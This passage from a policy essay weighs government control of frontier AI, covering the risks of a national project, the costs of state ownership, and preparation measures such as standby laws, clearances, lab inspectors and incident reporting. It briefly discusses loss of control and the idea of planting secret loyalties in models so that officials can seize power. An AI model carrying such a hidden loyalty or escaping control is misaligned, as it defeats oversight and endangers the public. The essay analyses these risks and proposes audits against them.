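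His safety objection is that a military race would be more careless than a commercial one. Hendrycks and his co-authors similarly worry that officials afraid of losing to a rival might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. By contrast, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

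*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) contains the best reply. If a national project brought all the country's frontier work together, slowing or stopping that work would mean coordinating fewer developers. If the project's leaders decided their plan was too dangerous, they could even switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. But centralising the work helps only if the leaders want to stop, and they would have justified the project as a race. A hurried project would probably also lack the safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends.

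Whoever runs a secret project could also use it to seize power. Coups normally need the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research group Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), warns that AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a model before it spread through the government. Or a few officials could keep the best systems for hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves. The report names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and a secret state project would bring all three groups together.

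A private lab could be dangerous in the same way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a small group could plan a coup with a model that a company uses only internally, and that governments' lack of oversight makes this easier. Some state involvement would therefore reduce the risk. The most important factor seems to be how many independent people can inspect and use the best models, which would rise if officials watched several competing labs and fall if development moved into a single secret project.

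Davidson and his co-authors want rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to frontier systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which a merger of the labs would make impossible. The rules and audits take time to develop, and a president acting quickly could take custody before they were ready.

### Costs at any speed

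Leicht worries that government control would weaken competition in the industry and drive away customers and investors. Adam Thierer's essay for R Street provides historical evidence. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to set US airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to fix it, concluded that the board protected the airlines so thoroughly that passengers would be better off if Congress abolished it. Thierer finds the same pattern in communications, where government-backed monopolies left customers with fewer choices.

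Partial state ownership also causes problems. The Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer fears that officials with similar influence over AI companies would use it to control the models' output. He notes that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has already threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

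Most of these examples concern governments that managed markets, whereas the case for securitising AI is that AI is dangerous. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept that overregulation of nuclear power may have done enormous harm, but note that hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. Thierer prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules. Taxes could share out AI's profits, but they would not stop a spy from copying a model. His history is therefore strong evidence against state ownership and a merged project, but only weak evidence against compulsory security. Going slowly would not avoid the harm he describes, because it comes from regulators and companies growing closer over decades.

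Leicht's remaining objection is that securitisation makes war more likely. If other countries lose access to the best AI, they may attack before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. He concedes that this argument fails if AI would be just as destabilising in civilian hands. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would feel threatened by a big enough lead even if the AI were in civilian hands.

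A sudden takeover would give China no time to find out what Washington intended, but a slow one would give it time to interfere. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that burying data centres to protect them from missiles would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and a rival could sabotage the site throughout.

### What could a government prepare now?

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose what they call "radical optionality". The government would avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the information, staff and flexible rules it would need to regulate well later. Egan and her co-authors propose something similar, as does *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

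None of them estimates how much time their proposals would save. The estimates below use the ordinary figures from the previous section's sum.

| Preparation | Interval it shortens | Possible saving | Cost if never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby law with a trigger | Gaining legal authority | 3 months, or up to 2 years if Congress is slow | Political effort, and a power that someone may misuse |
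| Secure chips and buildings, started now | Longest job, for custody | 9 months | Possibly tens of billions of dollars |
| Clearances for a core team | Longest job, for directed development | 5 months | Investigators' and applicants' time |
| Government evaluators inside labs | Recognising the danger | Up to 4 months | Salaries, and more people who could leak secrets |
| Incident reporting | Recognising the danger | Part of the same 4 months | Some paperwork |
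| Rehearsed emergency plans | Deciding to act | Up to 2 months | Officials' time, every year |

**A standby law** would authorise state control of AI in advance, as the 1916 clause did for the railways. Its value depends on how fast Congress would act without it. Egan and her co-authors note that the CHIPS Act, which subsidised chip factories, took over a year to pass, while the pandemic relief law of March 2020 took just over a week. Ordinary federal rules can take two or three years.

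Choosing the trigger is the hard part. A 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count, because it can update a definition much faster than Congress can. But this also gives the agency more power.

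**Security work** has the longest lead time, so it gains most from an early start. If it began now, it would overlap with the nine months the government needs to recognise the danger, decide and legislate. That would bring custody forward from September 2030 to December 2029, still 21 months after the middle date for automated AI research. Some of the spending would be useful even if no takeover followed, because safer chips would also protect private labs and their customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about losing foreign researchers, but that loss would begin only when the government restricted who could work in the new buildings.

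**Clearances** for 500 people would add only about 0.3% to the queue of pending investigations. The obstacle is the rule that stops contractors from building up a reserve of cleared staff, so the government would have to change or waive it. Winter and Bullock also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts who could advise the government in an emergency. Neither measure would help with researchers who are not citizens.

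Together, the clearances and the standby law would bring directed development forward from August 2028 to December 2027, three months before the middle date. But officials would have to start both before most of them were convinced that they needed either.

**Evaluators inside the labs** would help with that. Wasil and his co-authors borrowed the idea from nuclear safety, where the government posts resident inspectors to power plants. AI inspectors would have privileged access to security information, and an agency would also interview lab employees regularly. In one of their scenarios, AI has already made a lab's research two or three times as fast, and the next model makes it ten times as fast. Some employees are worried but don't know whom to tell. A two- or threefold speedup looked speculative in 2024, but METR's estimate for Anthropic is now close to that.

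Inspectors can also grow too close to the companies they inspect, as Kahn's airline regulators did. Rotating inspectors between labs might help, though each would then know several companies' secrets.

**Incident reporting** is the least burdensome of the six. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

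Reports from employees matter too, because a company may not recognise or admit its own problem. California protects lab staff who report catastrophic risks only if their job is to manage such risks. A bipartisan Senate bill would protect anyone at an AI company who told the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody had broken the law. Wasil and his co-authors would add a hotline staffed by specialists. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the government because the company's chief executive could talk to White House officials, which most employees can't do.

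**Emergency plans** would list who can do what under which law. Egan and her co-authors want an interagency group to keep these lists up to date and officials to practise with the companies. Such preparation might have avoided some of the confusion over Fable 5 in June.

Plans go out of date, though. The government published its national plan for cyber incidents in 2016 and did not substantively revise it for eight years. AI changes much faster. In the 180 days the White House took to write its AI Action Plan in 2025, the length of the software tasks AI could complete nearly tripled.

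### Do prepared powers get used?

Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a regulator that has a power will start to imagine reasons to use it. The best evidence on this comes from the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which lets a president activate more than 130 other legal powers by declaring an emergency. According to Egan and her co-authors, presidents had declared 71 emergencies under it by late 2025, of which 65 relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and only six on any of the other powers.

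So a power prepared in advance can go unused for decades, but presidents will use a broad and convenient one more than once a year. Many of those 65 emergencies led to sanctions on foreigners, as Congress intended, but presidents also tried to extend the same act to TikTok and tariffs.

Winter and Bullock reply that their proposals mostly give the government knowledge and staff, which are hard to abuse, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. The first argument is convincing for reporting and evaluators, but the second is weaker because the White House was closely involved in the 2026 decisions that critics considered abusive. Winter and Bullock left out any expansion of the Defense Production Act and similar emergency powers because they fear a government could use them to entrench itself. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of how officials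 can abuse such powers.

They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because a 5% chance of improving the outcome would be worth a 95% chance of wasting the money. This is reasonable for spending, where the worst result is waste, but not for coercive powers, because a power that has a 5% chance of preventing a disaster may have a larger chance of enabling an abuse.

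A standby law is therefore both the riskiest item in the table and one of the most useful. But the government can act without one, as its improvised recall of Fable 5 showed. A narrow law might be safer than improvising, provided someone other than the president decided whether the trigger had occurred, a court could review the order quickly, and the order expired unless Congress renewed it.

### Does predicting securitisation bring it about?

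Leicht worries that forecasts of securitisation can be self-fulfilling, because people end up asking how to securitise AI and stop asking whether they should. He says some forecasters have something to gain, and points to Wang, whose company, Scale AI, had recently won an important defence contract when *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. He thinks others say "the government will step in" when they only mean that AI will be a very big deal.

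The events of 2026 support him only in part. The main interventions had immediate causes that had little to do with forecasts: a contract dispute, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and a warning from Amazon. The best-known forecasters had expected a national project or a lockdown, but the government mostly controlled releases. Still, years of such talk may have made officials quicker to treat a faulty safeguard as a national security threat, though that effect would be hard to measure.

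Preparation could also make a crash programme more likely. A secure data centre needs a budget, contractors and guards, and the people whose jobs depend on it would have a reason to want it used. Chinese officials might also see the preparations as evidence that Washington was planning a bid for dominance. Winter and Bullock expect preparation to make a crash programme less likely, because a government with no good options is more likely to panic and launch one.

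They are probably right about reporting, evaluators and emergency plans, which would be useful even if the labs stayed private. Leicht's warning applies more to secure buildings and standby powers, which are mainly for a takeover that may never be necessary. A government could reduce that risk by letting private labs rent the buildings, so that the buildings' operators would have customers whether or not the state took control.
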